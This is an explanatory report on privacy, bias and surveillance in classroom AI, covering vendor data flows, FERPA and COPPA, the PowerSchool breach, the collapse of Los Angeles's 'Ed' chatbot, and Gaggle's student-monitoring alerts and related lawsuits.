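# Privacy, bias and surveillance in classroom AI, and teachers' willingness to use it

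## What classroom AI does and what it collects

Classroom AI is software that schools, teachers and students use to prepare lessons, mark work, tutor, check who wrote an essay, and watch for students in danger or at risk of failing. Some of it is generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in reply to a user's instructions. The rest sorts and scores, for example by estimating how likely it is that a machine wrote a paragraph. Schools usually license this software from vendors, outside companies that usually store the schools' data too. Student data (any information that can be linked to a student, including grades, typed prompts and usage records) therefore routinely passes to these companies.

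That arrangement raises a privacy worry about where the data goes. Parents and teachers also worry about bias, meaning unfair treatment of some groups of students, and about surveillance, the close watching of students and staff.

### Who uses it, and for what

To plan a lesson, a teacher types in a topic and a grade level, and the software returns a draft plan, a worksheet or a quiz. Lesson planning tools are teacher-facing, meaning only staff use them, and they can run without student data. Grading and feedback tools are also teacher-facing, but they need the student's work. The teacher supplies an essay and a rubric (the scoring guide), and the software returns comments and sometimes a mark. Tutoring is the main form of student-facing AI, which students use themselves. A student asks a chatbot such as Khanmigo for help with an equation, which creates a record of the conversation.

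Detectors of AI-written work estimate whether a person wrote a piece of text. Teachers usually run them on work that students handed in for another purpose. Monitoring software scans students' files, messages or browsing and alerts staff to possible danger, such as a threat or a mention of self-harm. It runs on accounts and devices that the school provides, without students opening or choosing it. Administrators and counsellors use risk prediction software to score a student's chance of failing or dropping out, based on attendance, grades and discipline records that the school already holds.

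One product can do several of these jobs, but school rules often treat them differently. New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, lets staff use approved AI tools for planning and office tasks. It forbids them to use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about placement, promotion and graduation.

### The path of one essay

Suppose a ninth-grader writes a personal essay in Google Docs about a family quarrel on holiday in Maine, and the teacher wants help with the comments. Two widely marketed tools, Brisk (approved in New York for a limited high-school pilot) and MagicSchool, have notices detailed enough to trace what happens next. The notices are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what the companies promise than of what their systems do.

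The teacher first connects a Google account. Under MagicSchool's *Privacy policy* (2026), which covers teachers who sign up for a free or "plus" account, this gives the company access to course and assignment details, information about the submission, and the text of the essay. The software can also add comments to the student's document. Brisk Teaching's *Privacy Notice* (2025) also lists class rosters and, for a feature that lets teachers inspect how a student wrote, the document's version history. The vendor may therefore have the student's name, class, essay, submission time and deleted sentences before any AI has run.

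The vendor then combines the essay with the teacher's instructions and the rubric into a prompt, and sends it to a model provider, the company that runs the language model. Khan Academy's *Subprocessors Overview* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenRouter as suppliers of its AI features. The model generates the feedback, and the provider can keep a temporary copy of the prompt. How long it keeps the copy depends on the product and the type of account. MagicSchool says that providers delete data from its teacher accounts within thirty days, unless the law requires them to keep it longer. In its *Notice of Magic School's Practices Relating to Children's Online Privacy*, it promises "zero data retention" by the providers for children under 13 on school accounts. Fiveable, an exam-preparation company, says in *School Data Privacy* that Anthropic retains data for seven days.

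Some vendors remove identifiers before this step. Fiveable says it sends the essay and rubric without the student's name or email address. EssayGrader's *What Is "Grading Data" and How Is It Used?* describes the student answers sent to OpenAI as anonymised, and warns teachers to leave legally protected personal information out of essays. These measures help with a name at the top of the page but do much less for a personal essay, where the story itself identifies the student.

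Storage probably involves more companies than a teacher would guess. Brisk Teaching's *Data Subprocessors* lists 22 outside firms. Seven receive content made in the service: OpenAI, Anthropic, the AI-writing detector GPTZero, the search company Perplexity, the writing tool Sapling, and two firms that monitor systems or run reports. Amazon, Microsoft Azure and Snowflake host or warehouse the data and receive every category of personal data except payment details. Yet the company says in its *Privacy Center* that it does not store student work once a task is complete. Both statements could be true if the stored content is what the teacher typed and what the software returned, though feedback on an essay tends to repeat much of it.

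The tools also log each step. MagicSchool may record a teacher's device, internet address, pages viewed, time spent on each and hours of access. When students under 13 log in themselves, it may record the features they use, the time of day and the links they click. Vendors need such records to fix faults, but Brisk's notice also allows school or district administrators to see account usage data, which can turn a technical log into a record of how a teacher works.

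Companies may also reuse the data they collect. Brisk Teaching says that it does not train AI models on what users enter. MagicSchool's general policy says the same of student data, but its notice for under-13s rules out training only for "general, commercial, or non-educational purposes", a narrower promise. Both companies keep the right to use de-identified data, from which they have removed names and other identifiers. Brisk may use it to develop other educational products, and MagicSchool may keep it after a school's contract ends. For identifiable data, MagicSchool offers deletion or return within 60 days of the contract's end, at the school's direction, while Brisk leaves schools to request deletion of data they no longer need. State rules on reuse are still changing. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* that the state's draft rule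 would also leave existing contracts unchanged.

Removing names does not always hide a student's identity. In *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Sparks (2026) describes a hypothetical case involving a student's essay about Maine. One teacher uploads reading exercises for a group of students with a type of dyslexia, and the essay shows signs of the same condition. Another teacher asks an AI tool for help with a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a holiday in Maine. Software that held all this information could identify the student, the disability and what is happening at home. Sparks notes that researchers have not tested re-identification on student data specifically, but they have shown that current models can often re-identify people in other anonymised data by matching background facts and writing style.

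### Privacy, bias and surveillance

The privacy concern with classroom AI is that information about a student will reach people, or be used for purposes, that the family did not agree to. A student could suffer if a disability or a family crisis became known, and a teacher faces legal risk. MagicSchool's terms of service require educators who act for a school to declare that they have authority to enter into agreements on its behalf and, if children under 13 will use the tool, authority to consent to the collection of those children's data. Many teachers who click "accept" probably have no such authority. The usual remedy is data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a service needs to work.

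Algorithmic bias occurs when software systematically treats groups of people differently in ways the task does not justify. A student could get a lower mark or harsher comments because of a trait unrelated to the quality of the work, and the teacher who passed on the mark could take the blame. MagicSchool acknowledges that its features may perform differently across groups, and says educators and schools remain responsible for reviewing the output. New York likewise holds teachers responsible for the accuracy of what they produce, although its approval process, which checks tools for privacy and security, does not yet cover bias.

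Surveillance is the continuous or routine watching of what people write, read or do, and it can do harm even if no data leaves the school. A student might have to explain a dark joke to an administrator, or might stop writing candidly. For teachers, the danger is that the logs will be used to judge their performance. Sparks describes a Microsoft classroom product that is supposed to let teachers see student activity in real time. A supervisor would also learn a fair amount about the lesson from the same feed.

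Detectors and monitoring software also make mistakes, and the number that matters most to an innocent student is the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a system wrongly flags. For example, if students wrote 950 of 1,000 essays themselves and AI wrote the other 50, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% would flag 19 of the honest essays. If it also caught 40 of the 50 AI essays, about a third of its 59 flags would be wrong. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag about 20 honest essays and catch 8 AI ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. The false positive rate can also differ between groups of students, which is a form of bias.

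### FERPA and the "school official"

Two federal laws govern most of the essay's path in the United States. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) gives parents access to their child's education records. It also bars schools that take federal money from disclosing identifiable information in those records without a parent's written consent, unless an exception applies. These rights pass to the student at 18.

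Classroom software depends on one of the exceptions. A school may share records with its own "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) an outside contractor can count as one. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* sets out four conditions:

- The vendor does a job for which the school would otherwise use employees.
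- The school has direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
- The vendor uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on.
- The vendor meets the criteria for a school official in the school's annual notice of FERPA rights.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains that without limits of this kind, the exception would cover any vendor that wanted records in order to sell something.

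Direct control is the hardest condition to meet when a teacher signs up alone. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors*, a column from the American association of college registrars, advises that accepting a vendor's standard online terms instead of negotiating a contract creates significant compliance risks. Brisk applies its own standard data agreement to teachers whose schools have not signed one. It is doubtful that terms nobody at the district has read give it direct control. Sparks reports that Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers with a pledge to align its student data protections with FERPA, then clarified in August 2026 that teachers who upload student work without district approval might still breach the law.

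Enforcement of FERPA is limited. Parents cannot sue a school under the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the Education Department investigates and can ultimately withhold federal funds.

### COPPA and the 2025 amendments

In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which regulates companies, whereas FERPA regulates schools. COPPA requires commercial websites and apps that are directed to children under 13, or that knowingly collect their data, to notify parents and get verifiable consent first. Parents may review and delete what a company has collected, and a company may not require a child to provide more data than an activity reasonably needs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces COPPA, says in its guidance that it lacks authority over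 most nonprofits, so the law may not apply to a nonprofit supplier such as Khan Academy.

Schools may consent in the parents' place only if the company collects data for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. Crowell & Moring's *Revised COPPA FAQs Clarify When Schools May Consent to Student Data Collection* explains that a school may not consent for parents if the company wants the data for behavioural advertising or commercial user profiles. MagicSchool and Brisk both rely on school consent for their youngest users.

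The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulations under the act, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates. Companies must keep a written security programme and may not hold children's data indefinitely. K-12 Dive (2025) expects schools to get clearer notices from vendors as a result. Companies also need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties for any purpose that is not integral to the service, and the FTC stated that training AI is not integral. This separate consent applies only to disclosure, so a vendor that trains its own model on data it already holds falls under the ordinary consent rules.

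The FTC's update to its children's privacy rule left out the provisions that would have mattered most to schools. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Kids' Privacy Rule Update Leaves EdTech, Students in Limbo* (2025) reports that earlier proposals would have written school consent into the rule and barred education companies from commercial use of data they obtained in schools. The FTC dropped these proposals to avoid a conflict with FERPA changes that the Education Department was planning. Those changes were still at the planning stage in July 2026. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) lists a FERPA proposal for that September, covering the definition of education records and disclosure to vendors, but cautions that such dates are often aspirational. For now, the limits on school consent rest on guidance.

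### What neither law foresaw

Both laws assume that data sits in a file that someone can find, correct and delete, but a trained model does not store data that way. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) points out that the FTC did not explain what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after the data has been used in training. Congress had no reason in 1974 to ask whether a student's prompts to a chatbot, or the memory file a chatbot keeps about that student, are education records. Neither law has a test for whether software treats groups of students evenly. COPPA does not cover teenagers. In March 2026 the Senate passed a bill to extend protection to them, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for March 9, 2026* (2026), but Congress was still debating it that August, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks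 different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026).

### Willingness and adoption

With the law this unsettled, a teacher's reluctance to use classroom AI would be understandable, but willingness to adopt a tool is different from adoption. Willingness is a teacher's stated readiness to use the tool, and adoption is actual use. Researchers often explain willingness with the technology acceptance model, mainly by how useful and easy to use the tool seems. A New York teacher may want AI to do the grading but not have permission to use it that way. Another teacher may distrust the software and still use it every week because the district has built it into the system that holds the class's assignments.

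## Student records held by companies: the PowerSchool breach and the Los Angeles chatbot

Teachers can usually decline to use a chatbot, but almost nobody at a school can opt out of the student information system, the central database of enrolment, grades, attendance, medical notes and staff details. PowerSchool sells one of the most widely used of these systems, and in December 2024 an intruder copied records from it on students and teachers across the United States and Canada. Earlier that year Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest US school district, launched a chatbot called "Ed" and withdrew it about three months later when AllHere, the start-up that built it, collapsed.

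### How the intruder got into PowerSchool

The PowerSchool breach was a theft from a records system. It was not an AI failure.

The fullest official account is the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), which draws on a forensic report by the security firm CrowdStrike and on answers from 33 school bodies. The intruder used the stolen login of a PowerSchool technical support contractor to enter PowerSource, the company's customer support portal. Support staff with enough permissions could enter a customer's own database from the portal to do maintenance. The intruder used this access to copy the student and teacher tables from one school system after another.

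Some ordinary precautions would have made the breach harder. PowerSource did not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond the password), according to Chaudhary's *IPC Rules*, a law firm's summary of the Ontario privacy commissioner's findings. Many Ontario school boards had also left remote maintenance switched on permanently, when they could have turned it on only for repairs. PowerSchool hired outside auditors to check its security, but the Alberta commissioner found that their assessments did not include PowerSource, so the resulting certificates did not cover the route the intruder took.

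It is not clear when the theft began. CrowdStrike traced the intruder's activity back to December 19, 2024. Someone had used the same login as early as August 16, but CrowdStrike could not establish who, and PowerSchool's database logs did not go back far enough to show whether that person reached any records. Prosecutors later said the hacker used stolen credentials between August and December. PowerSchool learned of the breach on December 28, when it received a ransom demand.

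### What was in the records

News reports gave the hacker's figures of 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. The ransom threat mentioned more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, while the plaintiffs suing PowerSchool put the number of people affected at about 50 million. Counts for particular places are firmer. PowerSchool first reported 790,362 victims to Texas, then raised the number to 881,249. Chaudhary gives 3.86 million people in Ontario and more than 5.2 million across Canada.

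PowerSchool and its customers disagree about how sensitive the data was. The company told the Alberta commissioner that the student table commonly held names, addresses, dates of birth and brief medical alerts such as "peanut allergy", and that most alert fields were empty or contained "none". The schools reported that in one Alberta system, 105,884 of 593,517 student records (18%) had something in the medical field, including diagnoses and medication, and 15,564 had a note about guardianship, such as the existence of a court order. Another school body listed photographs, citizenship documents, incident reports and whether a student identified as Indigenous.

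The commissioner accepted the schools' account and suggested PowerSchool might not have understood how its customers were filling in the fields. I think this is probably a general problem with free-text boxes, because staff type in whatever they need to remember and the vendor ends up holding information it never planned to protect.

Much of the stolen data was also old. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner found that it included student records going back to 1995 and teacher records going back to 2010 (*Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026). The breach there exposed 244,917 health-plan numbers that the education department had no legal authority to collect. Data minimisation would have protected those numbers regardless of PowerSchool's portal security.

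One Alberta school division ended its contract with PowerSchool in 2021, and in July 2022 it asked the company to purge its data and take the system offline. PowerSchool replied that the shutdown was complete. In January 2025, after the breach notice, the division's technician found that the old system was still live and still held the data. A PowerSchool account executive, forwarding the complaint to colleagues, wrote that the customer understood "that we don't delete their data". A Saskatchewan school division had a similar experience.

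### The ransom, the prosecution and the lawsuits

The hacker or hackers demanded about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. PowerSchool acknowledged in May 2025 that it had paid a ransom, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man sentenced to prison over data breach* (2025). Texas, which is suing the company, alleges in the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* that PowerSchool, relying on a video the thieves supplied, told schools in January that the thieves had deleted the data. Dallas's school district passed that assurance on to families. In May, extortionists approached districts in North Carolina, Oregon and Canada with samples that matched the stolen records.

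Schools also waited ten days to hear of the theft. In the contract terms that the Alberta commissioner examined, PowerSchool had promised notice within 72 hours of access by a third party. The company argued that the 72 hours should start only once it had confirmed whose data was taken. The commissioner disagreed, because the deadline ran from the time of access, and found that PowerSchool had violated the agreement.

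Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former student at Assumption University in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to the extortion. In October 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered about $14 million in restitution, according to *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). Court papers did not name PowerSchool, but the company confirmed to Global News (2025) that Lane was behind its breach. The conviction does not recover the data or establish how many other people have copies.

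The civil cases are unresolved. A federal court in California is hearing more than fifty lawsuits together. In March 2026 it let key claims proceed against PowerSchool and Bain Capital, the investment firm that bought a majority of PowerSchool in 2024. The plaintiffs allege that Bain pushed PowerSchool to cut staff and move security work to contractors overseas. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026) repeats those allegations but does not find them true, because a judge must assume they are true at that stage. A week later the same judge allowed claims against Movate, the contractor whose employee's login the thieves allegedly used, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). School districts, represented by the law firm Kessler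 Topaz, have brought their own class action for breach of contract. *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit* (2025), a page by the plaintiffs' firm Hagens Berman, still listed the litigation as active in late October 2026.

Two PowerSchool settlements from 2026 do not compensate victims of the breach. One, for $26.5 million, goes to investors who held PowerSchool stock when Bain bought the company (Richards, 2026). The other, which K-12 Dive puts at $17.25 million, concerns PowerSchool's college-planning product, Naviance, and is unrelated to the breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

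### Why a records breach matters for AI tools

Unlike a lesson planner, a tool that answers a parent's question about a missing assignment needs access to the student information system. The school has to let the tool's vendor into the records, which also opens them to the vendor's support staff and subcontractors, and to anyone who obtains their passwords. The PowerSchool thieves used this kind of access, which existed for legitimate maintenance.

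AI tools also collect the kind of free text that made the medical-alert field sensitive, and far more of it. A year of conversations with a tutoring chatbot reveals more about a child than a table of names and birthdays. But a vendor that receives one essay without a name holds much less data that could leak than PowerSchool did. The risk depends more on what data a tool can access and how long its vendor keeps it than on whether the tool uses AI. This is one reason to be careful with survey findings that link heavy AI use to reported breaches.

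### Ed, the Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles Unified hired AllHere to build a chatbot called Ed for up to $6 million over five years, according to Education Week (2024). In March 2024, Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent, presented Ed, an animated sun, as a personal assistant that would answer families' questions, in several languages, about grades and upcoming tests. It was also supposed to direct students to mental health resources and wake them in the morning. The district told the public that student data in Ed would stay confidential, in a secure environment.

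The district switched Ed off in June, after AllHere furloughed most of its staff and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024) gives the launch and shutdown dates and reports that the company blamed its finances. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September.

Most of what is known about how Ed, the Los Angeles chatbot, handled student data comes from Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering whom AllHere had laid off in April. Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, reported that Whiteley emailed warnings to the district and others in the weeks before AllHere's collapse. Whiteley alleges that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant (Privacy International, *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*).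 He also claims that AllHere shared those prompts unnecessarily with other companies and that seven out of eight requests ran through servers overseas (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The newspaper reported that such handling would have violated the district's contract. Whiteley says nobody at the district answered his warnings.

The district replied that its security measures barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without permission, according to LAist. But Whiteley's allegation was about where the data was processed, and a server can process a prompt without storing it. The rule also doesn't show that the company followed it. The district's inspector general opened an inquiry in July 2024 and interviewed Whiteley, as Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*. Opening an inquiry does not confirm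 Whiteley's account, which should be read as an allegation.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. None of the charges concerns student data. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* that Smith-Griffin told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020 when it had earned about $11,000, and listed New York City's schools as a customer when they were not. Prosecutors say this raised nearly $10 million. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty that December, according to Inner City Press (2024), and by April 2025 was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*.

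In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of Superintendent Alberto Carvalho, and Education Week (2026) reports that the searches related to the AllHere contract. The school board put him on paid leave, and he resigned in June (Dale, 2026). According to a brief radio item from KFYI (2026), he denied wrongdoing and prosecutors had filed no charges at that point. Los Angeles Unified has since barred students from using generative AI.

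### Which contract terms would have helped

Thieves stole student data from PowerSchool, a large, solvent company. AllHere was failing, and if Whiteley is right, the company itself spread student data. A contract can do different things in these two situations.

PowerSchool had already made many of the right promises in writing, including secure passwords, prompt notice and deletion when a contract ended. The Newfoundland and Labrador commissioner concluded that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to keep its commitments, and that the education department had no adequate way to check. Alberta's investigators found much the same. When they asked the school bodies about PowerSchool's security, many simply pointed to the contract. This is awkward for American schools too, because FERPA's "school official" exception requires the school to have direct control over the vendor's use of records.

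Narrow technical contract terms were the most likely to have stopped the theft. A contract could have required multi-factor authentication for every account with access to student records, including contractors' accounts. It could also have required remote access to close automatically after each repair and audits to cover every system connected to the database. Other terms would only have limited the damage. A clause requiring PowerSchool to prove it had deleted the data would have spared the division that left in 2021, and faster notice would have let people protect themselves sooner.

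Ontario's commissioner found that some boards' contracts lacked audit rights, limits on subcontracting and schedules for destroying data, and recommended penalties for vendors that break their terms. A single board probably could not win such terms. PowerSchool has more than 18,000 customers, and Chaudhary reports that the company refused to share its full forensic reports even where contracts required it. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) therefore includes a call for provincial governments to use their purchasing power on schools' behalf.

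Penalties would have done little in Los Angeles, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them. A deletion clause would also have been weak, because AllHere had lost most of the engineers who would have had to carry it out. The useful terms are those that take effect before a company collapses. The district could have limited each prompt to the data that the question required, and inspected a sample of real prompts before launch, which would have quickly settled Whiteley's main allegation. It could have demanded a list of every company that received prompts and the country where each processed them. It could also have kept the records on its own servers and given AllHere access that expired unless the district renewed it. A duty to disclose missed payrolls or large layoffs would have given the district more time, though a founder willing to deceive investors, as prosecutors allege, might not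 have honoured it.

The teachers' union standard for AI contracts, which a later section covers, includes terms on breaches.

### What teachers lost and how they reacted

The PowerSchool breach exposed teachers' data as well as students'. The teacher table commonly held names, addresses, phone numbers, employee numbers and email addresses, and some Alberta schools reported that it included social insurance numbers. How much of a teacher's data was exposed depended on the employer. In the Alberta system with 593,517 student records, only 51 of 28,156 staff had anything in the home address field. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the records included people who had left teaching years before.

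The clearest sign of a reaction among teachers is the California litigation, where the plaintiffs include teachers and teachers' unions, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC Customer Security Breach*, a page published by Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents them. In Los Angeles, Chapman (2024) reported that educators joined parents and advocates in criticising the rollout and collapse of Ed, while the school board went ahead with another AI-powered portal. Plaintiffs and public critics are self-selected, so these cases can't be used to estimate how many teachers became warier of classroom software. Even a wary teacher could have done little about PowerSchool, since the employer had put the teacher's details into the system.

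## Software that watches what students write: Gaggle and its rivals

Monitoring software collects what students write, including private searches, diary entries and, in one Arizona case, jokes a student had already deleted. Schools buy it mainly hoping to prevent suicides and violence. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that one vendor, Gaggle, tracks about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 US school districts. Its rivals include GoGuardian, Lightspeed Systems and Securly.

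### How an alert works

Schools give monitoring vendors access to what students do online. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to US schools. Seven said they get this access through students' school accounts, and four through software on school devices. Gaggle uses accounts, so it can also scan what a student writes on a family computer while logged in to the school account. Twelve of the 14 companies monitor around the clock, wherever the student is.

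Most of the companies scan email and documents in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, and ten monitor web browsing. Some also scan social media, and six monitor at least some activity on students' personal accounts.

A program then looks for signs of trouble. The simplest method matches text against a list of words, so an essay on *Macbeth* could set it off. Ten companies say they use AI. Typically that means a model trained on examples that people have already sorted into worrying and harmless. The model scores each new piece of text, and the software flags any score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more students who are in trouble and more who are not. It is hard for a school to judge where a vendor has set it, because most vendors publish little or nothing about their algorithms or likely error rates, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance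 Companies Monitor Students 24/7*. Four companies go further and give each student a "wellness" or "risk" score. One uses sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a text. (The European Union largely bans a related practice, inferring students' emotions from their faces or voices.)

Some vendors have people check flags. Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle employees look at a screenshot and alert the school if the problem might be serious. O'Daffer and colleagues found human review teams at only six companies, and Gaggle was not one of them. Bryan and Lurye are probably right about Gaggle, because the study relied on information on company websites. GoGuardian (2021) offered human review as an optional extra for Beacon, its product for spotting students at risk of suicide or violence. Schools without it would have to sort the alerts themselves.

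The alert gives school staff the student's name and the flagged text. If Gaggle thinks the danger is imminent, it phones school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers it may ask police to check on the student. Netsweeper, another vendor, also says it contacts police when needed. Districts can also ask police to respond to alerts that arrive after hours. State law sometimes requires schools to involve police, as in Tennessee, where since 2023 they have had to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately.

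### The Vancouver documents

Reporters for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of writing set off Gaggle's alerts. The district sent records with links to Gaggle's screenshots, not realising that the screenshots had no password protection. The reporters, like anyone else with the links, could open almost 3,500 student documents with the names still showing.

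Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and bullying. The files included poems, college essays and role-play sessions with AI chatbots. The investigation's headline comes from a question a student had typed into a search engine.

The district apologised, and Gaggle changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged in to a Gaggle account can open a screenshot. The company says it leaves links open until then because emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. A leaked link could therefore still work for up to three days.

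Unlike at PowerSchool, no theft was involved here, but the software had picked the most sensitive passages out of many ordinary files and stored them with students' names. Without monitoring, the same writing would have been scattered across thousands of accounts.

Nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of at least one alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the city's School of Arts and Academics the share was about one in four, perhaps because its students write more fiction and poetry. Many alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay on the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. One student at the arts school had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

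### Why most alerts can be false

The clearest figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed data that the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms. The officials were publicly defending the software, so they had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

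Gaggle mistakenly flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted photographs from photography students' accounts because it identified them as nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. Some students had copies on their own devices that showed the software was wrong. The district says it later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

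As with AI-writing detectors, most flags can be wrong simply because the software is searching for something rare. If 10 of a district's 10,000 students are in real danger, and the software catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 9 students who are in danger and about 100 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In real danger | 9 | 1 | 10 |
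| Not in danger | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Suppose monitoring software scans the writing of 10,000 students, 10 of whom are in danger. If it flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only 9 of the 109 flagged students, about 8%, are in danger. Catching all ten would barely change this share (10 in 110). Halving the error rate would help more, but about 50 of the 59 flagged students would still be safe. Human review can help a lot. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten false alarms and no real cases, 9 of the roughly 19 remaining students would be in danger.

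The answer also depends on what counts as danger. According to GoGuardian's 2021 product sheet, nearly one in five teenagers have seriously considered suicide. If they all count, 2,000 of the 10,000 students are in danger. The same software would then flag 1,800 of them and 80 others, so about 96% of its flags would be correct, and the district would have 1,880 students to help. Vendors can therefore truthfully claim to find many troubled students, while most of the alerts that suggest an emergency are false. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of those fell within the ten months, they would probably make up less than a tenth of the alerts.

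How much a false alarm matters depends on what the school does next. If a counsellor talks privately with each of the 109 students, finding nine real cases may well be worth the trouble. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, told the reporters that an alert was a chance to meet a student and build a relationship. The 100 mistakes are much harder to defend if the school responds by suspending students or calling the police.

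### Suspensions, arrests and involuntary hospitalisation

In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." She wrote this in a chat tied to her school email, which Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her that same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. The court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

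Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the comment as a "teachable moment". He has a point, since police made the arrest and a court chose the penalty. But Tennessee's reporting law was already in force, and a company that sells alerts there can expect some to reach the police.

The Arizona case had less drastic consequences but involved closer monitoring. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, describes a Marana High School student who was using a school Chromebook to write to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, the last of them a threat to shoot up the school unless he got a better mark, which he read aloud to his mother. He never sent or saved any of them, but within an hour the principal phoned his mother and said the school's technology had captured a threat.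 The school suspended him, although he had never been disciplined before. The family appealed without success, then sued, and the case is before a state trial court.

Marana uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly together, and warns students that it scans their email. Dunn thinks the student has a strong case, because in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021) the Supreme Court sharply limited schools' power to punish what students say off campus. But that case did not involve a school-issued laptop, and the district could argue that this matters.

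In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Officers told the school board that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, or about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be dangerous to themselves or others. It is unclear from these figures whether Gaggle found many children in serious danger or officers were quick to use a power that, according to a Southern Poverty Law Center attorney, many children remember as traumatic.

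Students are also monitored outside school software. Lurye describes a Florida girl whom police arrested after Snapchat's own detection system flagged a joke about school shootings and the company alerted the FBI. Removing Gaggle from school accounts would not have prevented that arrest.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students of Lawrence's two high schools, several of them student journalists or artists, sued the school district in federal court on August 1, 2025. They argue that scanning every student's account around the clock, without any reason to suspect the individual, is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and that removing students' files violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The Budget (2025), Lawrence High School's student newspaper, reported that, according to the complaint, the scanning began in November 2023 and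 Gaggle contractors are the first to review flagged files.

Student journalists worried that notes from a confidential source could trigger an alert and reach an administrator. After months of negotiation, the district agreed in 2024 to exempt them from Gaggle. The plaintiffs say the district never honoured the exemption.

The district says its administrators have qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. It also argues that the files Gaggle flagged were not protected speech. The immunity defence could succeed even if a court disliked the software, because few courts have ruled on this kind of monitoring.

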